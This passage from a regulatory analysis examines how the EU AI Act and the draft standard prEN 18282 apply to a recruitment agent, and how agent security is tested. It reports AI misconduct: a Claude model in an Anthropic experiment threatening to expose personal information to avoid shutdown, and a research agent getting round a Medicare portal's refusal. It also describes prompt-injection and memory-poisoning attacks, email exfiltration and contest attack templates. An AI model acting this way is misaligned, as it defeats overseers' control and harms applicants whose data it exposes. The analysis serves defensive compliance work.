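### Risk management and testing under Article 9

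The European Commission's *Article 9* requires the provider to run a risk management process throughout the system's lifecycle. The process starts with the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when customers use the system as intended. The provider also evaluates the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse and any that emerge from monitoring after the sale, and adopts measures to address all these risks.

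A doctored CV belongs in the first step because the recruitment agent's purpose is to read documents from strangers, some of whom will cheat. The harm is to fundamental rights, since an honest applicant loses a fair chance at the job, or 139 people lose control of their personal data. Misuse means use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. An example would be a recruiter using the agent to rank current staff for redundancy.

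Article 9(5) requires the provider to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, control those it cannot eliminate, and inform customers. The provider first judges whether the remaining risk is "acceptable", as the Act requires, and an authority may later disagree. Article 9(3) limits these duties to risks that the provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through design, development or technical information. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that this excludes harms from behaviour that emerges only in use and that the provider did not foresee. The duties probably do cover prompt injection, because a provider can mitigate it by restricting the agent's tools, even if nobody can eliminate it.

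Before selling the system, the provider must test that it meets all the requirements, including cybersecurity. Article 9(8) requires tests against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". A metric is the quantity the provider measures, such as the attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. A probabilistic threshold is the rate the provider will accept, which suits a system whose output varies between runs. The recruitment agent's provider might decide in advance that hidden text may change the score in at most 1% of 2,000 doctored CVs and may never trigger an email. Setting these limits first stops the provider from deciding what is good enough after seeing the results. But the provider still chooses the metric, the threshold and the attacks, so a system can score well because the attacks were weak.

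### What goes into the technical file

The provider must write all this down before the sale and keep it up to date. The European Commission's *Article 11* requires the file to "demonstrate" that the system complies. It must also allow compliance to be checked by national authorities and notified bodies, the independent organisations that carry out some conformity assessments. Small and medium-sized firms may use a simplified form that the Commission has to supply, and the 2026 amendment extended this option to somewhat larger "small mid-caps". The provider must keep the file for ten years after the sale.

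The minimum contents in the European Commission's *Annex IV* suit agents fairly well. The provider must describe how the system interacts with other software and AI systems, how its components feed into one another, and which third-party tools and pre-trained systems the provider used to develop it. For the recruitment agent, the description must cover at least the model, the harness, the applicant database, the email tool and the certificate-checking service.

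Item 2(h) of the annex reads, in full, "cybersecurity measures put in place", so a bare list of measures would satisfy it. Evidence that the measures work belongs under item 2(g), which requires the testing procedures, the metrics for accuracy, robustness and compliance with the other requirements, the test logs, and reports that the responsible people have dated and signed. Item 4 requires the provider to explain why the metrics are appropriate. Because there is no harmonised standard for cybersecurity yet, item 7 also requires the provider to describe in detail the solutions it adopted instead.

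*Article 15*, a summary by the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, separates evidence that an assessor can tick off from evidence that needs judgment. An assessor can tick off that the provider has run penetration tests, in which hired testers try to break in, or vulnerability scans, but must judge whether the tests cover all relevant scenarios and whether the protections are appropriate. The recruitment agent's file could pass every yes-or-no item even if nobody had ever tested the agent with a doctored CV. Fraunhofer FOKUS puts the maximum fine for breaching Article 15 at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

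### How much security is "appropriate"?

The legislators left the figures to standards and providers because no single figure would suit both a CV ranker and a system that controls a power grid. Article 8 requires providers to take into account the intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". Punzi and colleagues turn Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into a checklist of guiding questions for recruitment systems, but the provider still has to answer them.

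With the current state of the art, nobody can fully prevent prompt injection, so "appropriate" security cannot mean full prevention. But if competing products ignore invisible text and cannot email applicants' files to strangers, a provider whose agent lacks these protections will struggle to show that its security is appropriate. The state of the art also changes as attacks and defences improve, and paragraph 1 applies throughout the system's lifecycle.

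Matching the best products on the market may still not be enough, because Article 9(5) requires the remaining risk to be acceptable. Article 9(3) excludes risks that the provider cannot reasonably mitigate, but this is a poor defense for an agent, since the provider can always remove a tool. If the recruitment agent cannot use an email tool safely, the provider can sell the agent without one.

How much a threshold protects people depends on how employers use the agent. Suppose a large employer runs 200 searches a year, and five applicants in each search hide instructions in their CVs. About ten of these 1,000 attempts would work at a success rate of 1%, and about one at 0.1%. A single email containing 139 people's files might do more harm than ten inflated scores, so the provider would need a stricter threshold for data theft than for score changes. It could weigh the cost of each further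 safeguard against the harm it prevents, but there is no agreed monetary value for unfairly missing out on a job. *Risk Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, an article on proportionality in the Act, says further guidance is needed.

### Does Article 15(5) cover prompt injection?

Gardhouse and Oueslati object that the Act names "discrete, familiar threats" and leaves out prompt injection. In their longer paper with Kolt, they add that the Act's list of attacks focuses on tampering at specific points and neglects attackers who have an agent carry out a plan over time or combine harmless actions into a harmful one. Data theft through a CV combines actions in this way, because the recruitment agent may both read applicants' records and email an applicant.

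This criticism of the list is fair, but the duty is wider. Gardhouse and colleagues themselves consider Article 15 broad enough to address many forms of manipulation. The article's general sentence on third parties fits applicant 87 well. He was allowed to submit a CV but not to set his own score. The score is an output, and the vulnerability is the model's inability to separate instructions from data. The list sets out what the solutions "shall include, where appropriate", which implies that they may have to include more. Lewis Silkin's *AI contracts*, a law firm's note, also presents the general duty first and the named attacks as vulnerabilities that the solutions should address where appropriate.

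Hidden text arguably fits the list as well, since the Act describes adversarial examples as inputs "designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". Researchers first used the term for inputs like slightly altered images that a classifier mislabels. A score of 96 for a payroll accountant with two years as an assistant is also a mistake from the employer's point of view, although one could object that a model that follows a hidden instruction is doing what its training taught it to do.

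Nannini and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different argument, reasoning that any standard for systems that call tools must address the agent's privileges because the cybersecurity duty itself requires this. The draft European standard also defines prompt injection, though a draft has no legal effect.

The broad reading is better, and a provider that ignored prompt injection would be taking a serious legal risk. The criticism still matters in practice, because a provider that works through the five named attacks may never test a doctored CV, and an assessor using the same checklist may not notice the omission.

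### Agents that exceed their authority, and users who misuse them

Article 15(5) covers attacks by outsiders on the agent, so it does not apply when an agent harms outsiders without having been manipulated. It did not apply when OpenAI's research agent got round the Australian Medicare portal's refusal in June 2026, because no third party had manipulated the agent. It also would not apply if the recruitment agent found a password and used it to finish a background check.

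Paragraph 4 might apply if such behaviour counts as an error or fault. Recital 75, in the Act's explanatory preamble, supports this reading. Under it, systems should be resilient to "harmful or otherwise undesirable behaviour" that results from limitations in the system or its environment, and its text includes a reference to unexpected situations. Gardhouse and colleagues are more sceptical because the Act treats robustness mainly as backups and fail-safes, which leaves the pursuit of a goal by unintended means largely out of scope.

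One of their examples is an Anthropic experiment in a simulated company, where its model Claude was told to pursue a broad goal. Claude found emails showing that managers planned to shut it down, and threatened to reveal personal information unless they cancelled the plan. No component had failed, so a backup would not have helped. However, paragraph 4 only says that redundancy "may" achieve robustness. A rule that stops the agent whenever a website or database refuses it access would arguably be a fail-safe too.

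Article 9 is a firmer basis because, after the incidents of 2026, a provider can hardly call this behaviour unforeseeable, and it can reduce the risk through design by withholding credentials and restricting web access. But Article 9 covers only risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. An agent creates such a risk if it reads an applicant's private records, but may not if it only leaves a test file on another company's server. Human oversight under Article 14 can help only if someone notices the agent's behaviour in time.

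The Act addresses this behaviour most directly through its rules for model companies. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate those risks. A voluntary code of practice spells out these duties and lists loss of control as one of four risks that the companies must always assess. The recruitment agent's provider benefits only indirectly. The model company must give it enough information to have a "good understanding" of the model's capabilities and limitations, but Gardhouse and colleagues note that this duty is vague and that the provider has little power to demand more.

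Article 15(5) also fits poorly when the person manipulating the agent has permission to use it. In another Anthropic experiment, Claude ran an office vending machine, and employees talked it into steep discounts. A later version at the Wall Street Journal lost over $1,000 and gave away a games console. The people in both cases were customers entitled to use the machine. If a recruiter talks the recruitment agent into raising a friend's score, it is unclear whether the recruiter is an "unauthorised third party". It is also unclear whether the term covers an approved tool supplier who later adds a hostile sentence to a tool description. This doubt would disappear if "unauthorised" described the act, but in the text it describes the person.

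### Tasks with no single right answer

Measuring accuracy requires a way to tell right answers from wrong ones. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance and must balance efficiency, equity and local priorities. Ranking 140 applicants is similar, since two experienced recruiters would probably choose different top fives. The provider can measure whether the agent copied a certificate's date correctly and how often it agrees with recruiters, but recruiters may share a bias. The consistency requirement adds little, because assessors usually measure consistency as variation in accuracy or robustness over time.

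Robustness is a better fit because it concerns stability. The provider can rank the same 140 CVs several times, add hidden text to one of them, and rank them again. If that applicant's position changes more than it did across the earlier runs, the text probably had an effect, whatever the correct ranking is. A test for data theft doesn't need a correct ranking either, because the agent should never email applicants' files to an outsider. So the lack of a correct ranking weakens evidence of security less than it weakens evidence of good hiring decisions.

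Milder forms of manipulation are still hard to assess. An applicant might openly copy phrases from the job advertisement into his CV. If his score rises, an assessor can call this a mistake only if she knows roughly what the score should have been. The law adds to this difficulty because, as *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) finds, the definition of robustness and the related provisions remain insufficiently specified. Two providers could therefore report robustness figures that measure different things. Gardhouse and Oueslati want the harmonised standards to explain how accuracy, consistency and robustness apply to open-ended tasks.

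### Which provision reaches which attack

The high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so no authority has enforced these provisions, and the table is based on their wording. A cell is marked "Doubtful" where the text supports more than one answer.

| Attack or failure in the recruitment agent | Article 15(5), cybersecurity | Article 15(4), robustness | Article 9, risk management |
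|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in a CV raises a score | Yes, under the general duty | Doubtful: an attack may not be an "error" | Yes |
| Hidden text makes the agent email applicants' files to an outsider | Yes, under the general duty | Doubtful, for the same reason | Yes |
| Someone poisons the training data or the rented model | Yes, the Act names both | Doubtful, for the same reason | Doubtful where the provider cannot inspect the model |
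| An approved supplier adds a hostile sentence to a tool description | Doubtful: the supplier may not be "unauthorised" | Doubtful, for the same reason | Yes |
| An outsider plants a false note in the agent's memory | Yes | Doubtful: storing notes may not be "learning" | Yes |
| Another agent passes on an outsider's hidden instruction | Yes | Doubtful, though the text mentions "other systems" | Yes |
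| A recruiter talks the agent into favouring a friend | Doubtful: the recruiter is an authorised user | Doubtful, though the text mentions contact with people | Yes, as foreseeable misuse |
| The agent exceeds its authority without an attacker | No | Doubtful: no component has failed | Yes, if it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights |

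## What does the draft European cybersecurity standard ask for?

Article 15(5) does not specify how the recruitment agent's provider should test the agent against attack or how good the result has to be. CEN and CENELEC are writing a standard on this. In May 2026 they released a draft, prEN 18282, for public enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies collect comments and vote. The free sample, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), contains the contents list, the introduction, the scope and most of the definitions. The full text is about 55 pages long and costs at least €149.80 in the German standards body's edition, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Only the titles and page numbers of clauses 5 to 12, which contain the requirements, are free to read. They show how the drafters divided the subject and how much space they gave each part, but a clause's length does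 not show how strict it is.

### The order of work

The clauses follow the order of a provider's work. Clause 5 sets up the framework, and clause 6 covers the "relevant circumstances", a phrase from Article 15(5). These include the operating context, the assets to protect and the conditions of use. For the recruitment agent, the provider would probably record that anyone can submit a CV, that the database holds personal data and that the agent can send email.

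Clause 7 deals with vulnerabilities, such as the model's inability to separate instructions from data. Clause 8 deals with threats, such as an applicant who hides a command in a CV. In clause 9, the provider determines which risks are relevant. The draft defines a cybersecurity risk as the size of a possible loss combined with its probability, so data theft could outrank score changes even if it were much less likely. Clause 10 covers measures, clause 11 covers testing, and clause 12 covers documentation, including the instructions for use.

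Clauses 7 and 8 each end with a part on the links between vulnerabilities, threats and measures. If the text matches those titles, a provider that uses an input filter would have to name the weakness and the attack that the filter is meant to address, whereas Annex IV of the Act seems to allow it to simply list the filter in its technical file. The order also makes it harder to overlook prompt injection, because the provider starts from what its agent reads and can do rather than from the Act's list of attacks.

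### Four principles

The draft's introduction gives four principles for interpreting it. The standard applies to high-risk systems, but makers of other systems may use it too, so the maker of the inbox assistant could follow it voluntarily.

The draft standard covers only security that is specific to AI. Conventional security for the servers and software around the system is still necessary but outside the scope. This boundary is hard to apply to agents. For example, limiting the recruitment agent's database account to a single vacancy is ordinary access control, but it is also one of the best ways to limit the damage from a hidden instruction. The draft doesn't settle whether such a limit is in scope, because it defines conventional cybersecurity only as cybersecurity that is not specific to AI.

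Nannini and colleagues expected the standard to address where a provider should enforce an agent's privileges, and they reported that the draft lists open-ended code execution as a risk. They worked from January 2026 documents, which the drafters may have changed since. No clause title in the May version mentions agents, tools or permissions, although the clauses on assets, operating circumstances or control measures could cover them.

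The drafters also accept that nobody can eliminate every cybersecurity risk, so they aim for mitigation that is proportionate, based on evidence and in line with the state of the art. A provider could therefore conform to the standard even if hidden text sometimes fools its agent.

Finally, a provider may use alternative measures where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", if it can justify them in the technical documentation. The drafters allow this because security techniques are not equally mature or available for every type of AI system. The recruitment agent's provider would need this flexibility because it rents its model and cannot inspect the training data for poisoning. It might instead have the agent score a fixed set of CVs after every model update and look for unexplained changes. But a provider could also call a technique unattainable when it is merely expensive, and the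 introduction gives no test to distinguish the two.

### How the draft defines the attacks

Unlike the Act, the draft defines prompt injection, and it distinguishes two forms. In direct prompt injection, an attacker gives the system crafted input containing instructions, to influence its behaviour "contrary to its intended use". In indirect prompt injection, the attacker has the same aim but embeds the instructions in data that the system later processes as input. A note gives documents, web content and retrieved information as examples. Applicant 87's white text is a clear case of the indirect form. A recruiter's message that persuades the agent to raise a friend's score is an example of the direct form, if a recruiter counts as an attacker.

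The draft is inconsistent about who can be an attacker. Its introduction repeats the "unauthorized third parties" of Article 15(5), while its definition of cybersecurity uses "malicious third parties", a phrase from recital 76. The difference matters for approved tool suppliers who turn hostile, because they are malicious but perhaps not unauthorised. The draft's definition supports including them, but a standard cannot widen the Act.

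Other definitions in the draft fit agents better than the clause titles suggest. In the Act, data poisoning concerns training data, but the draft's definition includes data that the system uses while running or retrieves from storage, which would cover a false note in the agent's memory. The draft also defines "model input theft" as the unauthorised extraction or disclosure of what goes into the model, which here includes the CVs of the other 139 applicants.

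The draft defines adversarial examples more narrowly than the Act does. In the draft, an adversarial example is an input with a small change that causes significantly different and unwanted behaviour, whereas the Act covers any input designed to cause a mistake. Several lines of hidden text may not count as a small change. They fit more easily under the draft's definition of model evasion, which covers any attack that alters a system's correct behaviour on particular inputs.

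The table matches attacks on the recruitment agent with these definitions. The last column is inferred from the definitions and the titles in clause 10, so the text of the clause may assign an attack differently.

| Attack on the recruitment agent | Closest definition in the draft | Likely place in clause 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in a CV raises a score | Indirect prompt injection, model evasion | 10.6, perhaps 10.3 |
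| Hidden text makes the agent email applicants' files | Indirect prompt injection, model input theft | 10.6, perhaps 10.4 |
| An outsider plants a false note in memory | Data poisoning | 10.1 |
| The rented model has a hidden defect that someone planted | Model poisoning | 10.2 |
| A supplier adds a hostile sentence to a tool description | Indirect prompt injection | 10.6 |
| A recruiter talks the agent into favouring a friend | Direct prompt injection, if the recruiter is an attacker | 10.6 |

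The table omits agents that exceed their authority on their own, because the draft, like Article 15(5), covers only attacks by third parties.

### Five attack families and one short clause

Clause 10 is the longest part of the draft, with 25 sections over about eleven pages. For each of the five weaknesses that Article 15(5) names, it has separate sections on how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks.

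The definitions clarify two terms that the Act leaves vague. A "control" is a measure that limits, contains or manages the consequences of an attack over time, so a cap on the number of applicant records the agent can read in one search would qualify. Controls can be organisational as well as technical, so a rule that a recruiter checks every unusually high score might count, even though Article 15(5) mentions only technical solutions. A "model flaw" is a weakness in the model's design, architecture, configuration or implementation that an attacker exploits.

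Prompt injection most obviously belongs in clause 10.6, "Threats related to generative AI models (including LLMs)". This clause is not divided into the five steps. In DIN's edition it is less than a page long, since clause 11 starts on the same page.

The short clause may cover more than its length suggests. It could refer back to measures elsewhere in clause 10, and if hidden text counts as model evasion, clause 10.3 provides all five steps for it. One sentence could require ordinary software to check every tool call before it runs. Still, the drafters organised clause 10 around the Act's list and gave the least space to the models that most agents run on. Before the May draft, The Future Society, a policy institute that Nannini and colleagues quote, predicted that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". The titles in clause 10 give little reason to reject that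 prediction.

### Tests without a visible pass mark

Clause 11 lists several kinds of test, including poisoning-resistance, adversarial, confidentiality and red-team tests. In red-team tests, people or programs act as adversaries and look for failures. One part of the clause covers events in the system's life cycle that trigger testing. The section on adversarial testing includes a part on what the tester assumes the attacker knows. That assumption can change a result considerably, because an applicant who knows how the agent filters CVs can write hidden text that gets past the filter.

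A provider who wants to know how good the result has to be would turn to clause 11.9, "Acceptance criteria". In CEN-CENELEC's edition, that clause, the red-team testing clause before it and the documentation clause after it all begin on page 39, so red-team testing and acceptance criteria together fill less than a page.

According to the last sentence of its scope, the standard provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution adequately achieves a security goal. Less than a page can hardly contain pass marks for every kind of attack on every high-risk system. Some criteria may be elsewhere, for instance in clause 5.3, "Required outcomes", or among the measures in clause 10.

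"Objective" may also mean less than it seems to. The companion draft on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), requires providers to establish objective criteria for risk acceptability but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Criteria can be objective in this sense if the provider fixes them in advance and anyone can check whether the system meets them. The cybersecurity draft probably uses the word the same way, because it has no risk management system of its own and feeds its results into the general one. The recruitment agent's provider would then have to choose and defend its own limit on successful attacks. One provider could set the limit at 1% and another at 0.1%, and both could conform.

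### The companion drafts

The cybersecurity draft is one of seven main standards that CEN and CENELEC are preparing for high-risk systems, and it is meant to be used with the others. One of these, the risk management draft prEN 18228, implements Article 9. Its contents list includes a management policy for setting acceptability criteria, a test plan, and an annex on criteria for interference with fundamental rights. It defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as including intentional misuse, so it covers a recruiter who favours a friend even if the cybersecurity standard excludes her. Nannini and colleagues add that the provider must consider how autonomous the system is when identifying risks.

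prEN 18229-2 covers accuracy and robustness. For an agent that misbehaves without an attacker, the drafts probably leave the same doubts as Articles 9 and 15 themselves.

The scope of some draft standards is still changing. In December 2025, the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce, described prEN 18229-1 as covering logging, transparency and human oversight. By May 2026, the draft's title in CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) mentioned only logging, though the risk management draft from the same month still cites the old title. The titles do not make clear where human oversight is now covered, which matters here because the recruitment agent's safety depends partly on a recruiter's approval.

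Two further drafts cover bias and the quality of datasets. The seventh, EN 18286 on quality management, is the only one CEN and CENELEC have published. None of the seven covers the rented model by itself. The European Parliament's research service notes that, as of October 2026, the European Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models.

### The enquiry and the timetable

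The enquiry on the cybersecurity draft was due on 27 August 2025 but began on 7 May 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's project record. The Commission had reviewed a working version in 2025 and, ETUC reports, wanted a series of improvements before the text could qualify as a harmonised standard. The drafting team then began a comprehensive rewrite. The German consultation closed on 15 July, but the outcome of the European vote was still not known by late November.

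After a positive vote, the standard would be published without the usual second vote. CEN and CENELEC introduced this shortcut in October 2025 to speed up the AI standards. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the committee would then leave the enquiry comments for the next version. Nannini and colleagues report that the shortcut applies to six of the most delayed drafts. The cybersecurity draft is almost certainly among them, since only six of the seven main drafts had not yet entered the enquiry stage. If so, a national body that objected to the short clause on generative models could not get it changed in the first edition. A negative vote would let the drafters fix such weaknesses but would delay the standard further.

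CEN-CENELEC's record gives 12 January 2027 as the publication date, which misses the target of late 2026. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then reviews each published standard and submits it for citation in the Official Journal only if it accurately reflects the Act. For the quality management standard, this stage took about three months, from adoption on 12 July 2026 to citation on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. At the same pace, the cybersecurity standard would be cited in mid-April 2027, about seven and a half months before the duties for recruitment systems begin. This estimate is optimistic because the Commission has already found fault with one version.

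A further delay to the standard would not postpone the duties. In November 2025, the Commission proposed applying the high-risk rules only once the standards and other support tools were ready, but the legislators chose fixed dates. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points this out and warns companies not to plan on another extension. The recruitment agent's provider may therefore have to comply on 2 December 2027 without a cited cybersecurity standard.

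### What a provider can rely on until then

So far, only EN 18286 provides a presumption of conformity, and a firm could meet that standard in full and still sell an agent that follows instructions hidden in a CV.

To show that the agent meets the security requirements, the provider still has to argue from the wording of Articles 9 and 15. It can buy prEN 18282 and use it as a guide, but the draft is not a European Standard and may change without notice, according to the warning on its cover. Published security standards that were not written for the AI Act, such as ETSI EN 304 223, can also help show the state of the art. A market surveillance authority may take these documents into account, but it does not have to presume that an agent built to follow them complies.

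The provider can do much of the work before the text is final. It can list what the agent reads and which tools it can call, and test both forms of prompt injection. It can also plan all five steps for dealing with hidden instructions, even if clause 10.6 ends up requiring less. The acceptance limits are harder to prepare, because an authority might reject the provider's figure and the draft may never include one.

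## How is an agent's security tested?

Article 9 requires the recruitment agent's provider to test the agent before selling it, but neither the Act nor the free part of the draft standard explains how to attack a system that chooses its own steps. Over the last few years, researchers and model companies have developed a method in which the tester builds a copy of the agent's working environment, plants attacks in the material the agent reads, lets the agent do its job, and counts how often the attacks succeed. The count depends so much on the tester's choices that two careful testers can report very different figures for the same agent.

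### A test of the recruitment agent

The tester starts by listing everything the agent can do. Nannini and colleagues regard an inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people as the provider's most basic compliance task, and a security test needs the same inventory. The shortened example below, for the recruitment agent, includes a calendar because such agents often schedule interviews.

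| Tool | Permission | What an attacker might want | Where the tester looks afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open CVs and cover letters | Files for this vacancy | A way to get hidden text to the model | The text the model received |
| Search the web | Any public page | Applicant data inside a requested web address | The list of requested addresses |
| Applicant database | Read and change all records for this vacancy | A higher score | The scores, next to those from a clean run |
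| Email | Any address in the applicant database | Other applicants' files | The outbox |
| Calendar | Create and move interviews | An interview slot without an invitation | The calendar entries |
| Memory | Save notes for later searches | A false hiring rule | The saved notes |

The tester then turns the third column into precise goals. "Applicant 87 scores above 90" is a better goal than "the ranking is unfair", which is open to argument, because anyone can check it. The goals should also resemble the agent's normal work. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email. A fake marketing message in the inbox instructs the assistant to mark a warning about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

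She also has to decide what the attacker controls and knows. An applicant controls his own CV and perhaps a web page it links to, but not the tool descriptions. He may know nothing about the scoring system, or he may have used the same product at a former employer. In the study by Dziemian and colleagues, attackers saw the whole conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which tool call they had to trigger. Real attackers usually know less, so the researchers treat their results as an upper bound on what a single planted text can do, not as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

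The copy of the environment should contain the real harness, the same model version and the real permissions, but invented applicants. Its email tool should save messages to a file instead of sending them. Before any attack, the tester takes the recruiter's role and openly asks the agent to do what the attacker wants, such as emailing one applicant's file to another applicant. If the agent cannot do this even for its own user, a failed attack is not evidence that it resists attacks.

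She runs the payroll search first without an attack, then with one doctored CV among the 140. She repeats both many times because the model's output varies. The main result is the attack success rate. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) warn in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* that a rate from one session may not be reproducible.

The attack success rate means little without the agent's success rate at its ordinary work. Suppose the agent completes 96% of clean searches without a checkable error, such as a missing score or an invitation to the wrong person. In 2,000 searches with a doctored CV, it completes 93%, raises the attacker's score in 14 (0.7%) and never emails a file. The provider then adds a filter that discards every CV containing anything resembling an instruction, and the 0.7% falls to zero. But the filter also discards an honest applicant whose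 cover letter asks the employer not to contact her current boss, and the attack success rate doesn't reflect that error.

### Fixed benchmarks

A provider can use existing tests for some of its security testing. The best-known collection is AgentDojo, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes AgentDojo as simulating four settings (an office workspace, a bank, a travel service and Slack) in which the agent's tool calls change stored data. Each test pairs a user's task, such as summarising unread email for a team leader, with an attacker's task, such as sending calendar entries to an outside server. AgentDojo inserts the attack text at a marked place in a realistic email or file. After each run, ordinary code checks what the agent did, such as whether it sent an email or moved money. AgentDojo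 also gives the agent each attacker's task as an open request, to check whether the agent can do it at all.

*Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) counts 97 tasks and 629 security cases in the benchmark, while *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks* counts more than 900 pairs, probably because the benchmark has grown. The email-agent paper also reports early results from InjecAgent, another benchmark from 2024. Attacks succeeded against an agent built on GPT-4 in 24% of cases, and in 47% when the attackers added a stock "hacking prompt" to their instructions. These figures don't reliably indicate how a current model would perform, but they show that a change in the attacker's wording can nearly double the success rate.

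AgentDojo's built-in attacks are fixed templates. The simplest, according to *PI-Hunter* (2026), puts the word "TODO" in front of the attacker's goal. A developer who knows the templates can train a model to ignore them, but the model may still follow an attack that is worded differently.

AgentDyn, an extension of AgentDojo by Li and colleagues (2026), has longer tasks in shopping, software development on GitHub and daily life, and the agent has to adjust its plan along the way. *StepGuard* (2026), which uses AgentDyn to test a safety filter, notes that AgentDyn also contains helpful instructions from third parties. An agent therefore can't pass by ignoring every instruction in outside text, because it would fail at its tasks. Tests of recruitment agents need such cases too, since a job advertisement may link to a page that tells applicants and recruiters which certificates to accept.

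*AutoDojo* (2026), another benchmark for testing defences, reports that AgentDyn has 60 user tasks and 28 attacker tasks, which combine within their settings into 560 attack cases. It also sorts the user tasks by how much the request leaves open. Only 18 are fully specified, while 30 leave details for the agent to find and 12 leave open which action to take. "Invite the best five applicants" would probably fall in the second group, because the recruiter specifies the action but the CVs determine who is invited. This gives an attacker an opening that a request with a fixed list of names would not.

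AutoDojo also reports AgentDyn's test results for CaMeL, a defence that limits by design what the agent can do. Every model tested with CaMeL scored zero on attack success and zero on ordinary tasks, whether or not it was under attack. CaMeL needs detailed policies for each setting, and without suitable ones an agent may resist attacks only because it does nothing.

None of these benchmarks covers hiring. Srivastava and colleagues insist that test inputs should match the application's own field, so the provider would have to write its own hiring tasks, perhaps within AgentDojo's framework. It also shouldn't assume that a model that resists one kind of attack will resist another. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) compares 13 models from six companies on AgentDojo to test whether their security ranking stays the same when the attack arrives by a different route. The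 title suggests that the ranking may change.

### Programs that search for attacks

In automated red-teaming, a program writes the attacks and improves them. *PI-Hunter* describes AgentVigil, which uses an evolutionary algorithm. It alters a set of attack texts, tries them on the agent, keeps the most effective and alters those again. It needs only the agent's responses, not access to the model's internals. AgentVigil scores each text by its success rate and adds a bonus if the text breaks a task that no earlier text had broken. Without the bonus, the program might keep refining only one trick, such as the fake note from the HR department in applicant 87's CV.

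*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) replaces the algorithm with an AI agent. The tester gives this attacking agent a harmful goal and a check for whether it has succeeded. The attacking agent looks up notes on earlier successes and failures with similar goals, then plants text in user requests, tool descriptions or the data that the target reads. It can also spread an attack over several steps. For example, it might plant a false hiring rule in the recruitment agent's memory, then exploit the rule in a later search. After each attempt, it revises its approach based on the result.

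A program can try thousands of variants of a hidden instruction, which no consultant would do by hand. But each attempt requires a run of the agent, and a full payroll search involves 140 CVs, so the tester would probably cut that to a handful. Cost is also why *AutoDojo* covers only two models on AgentDyn. A program like DTap's tests only the goals it is given, so it will not check whether an applicant can take over an interview slot unless someone thought of that goal.

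### Public competitions

People are better at finding attacks the tester did not expect, and a contest can attract hundreds of participants. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin et al., 2025) describes the largest contest so far, which ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Almost 2,000 participants competed for $171,800 in prizes and made about 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 models. The models ran as agents in 44 simulated deployments, each with tools, rules and a forbidden outcome, and participants did not know which model they were attacking. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly on every forbidden outcome.

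Attacks hidden in outside data succeeded 27.1% of the time on average, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed into the chat. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, at 36.8% and 4.2%. The recruitment agent is exposed mainly to hidden attacks, because applicants reach it through their documents. The organisers then replayed 4,700 of the best attacks against 19 models. A single try succeeded in between 20% and 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model, and ten tries succeeded in nearly all of them for most models.

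Dziemian and colleagues describe the sequel, which focused on hidden instructions. Under a new condition, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the final reply to the user. This condition fits the case of applicant 87, whose trick works best if the recruiter sees a normal ranking with sensible reasons. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

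Despite the 0.5% rate, participants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. For every model, the number of successful attacks grew roughly in line with the number of attempts, so attackers did not seem to be running out of ideas. One attack template, in which the attacker tells the model that it is inside a simulation with a control panel, worked with small changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Another, which began with harmless material such as a job application and then added commands, also worked on nine models.

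The contest shows how much an attack success rate depends on the denominator. Participants could try an attack, read the agent's reply, and decide whether to submit the attempt for judging. The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions. Dziemian and colleagues use the lower figure. They also asked model companies to switch off their filters, so the results describe the models without that protection. A recruitment agent might resist attacks better than its model did in the contest if its harness blocks suspicious tool calls, or worse if it has wide permissions.

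### Red-teaming agents in use

Contests and benchmarks give the agent a short task in a simplified setting. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) instead ran six agents continuously for two weeks. Each had its own virtual machine, a memory, a command line and a chat server, and the researchers helped the agents set up email accounts. Two used Claude Opus 4.6 and four used Kimi K2.5. Twenty AI researchers then talked to the agents, some as the agent's owner and others as strangers, and tried to make something go wrong.

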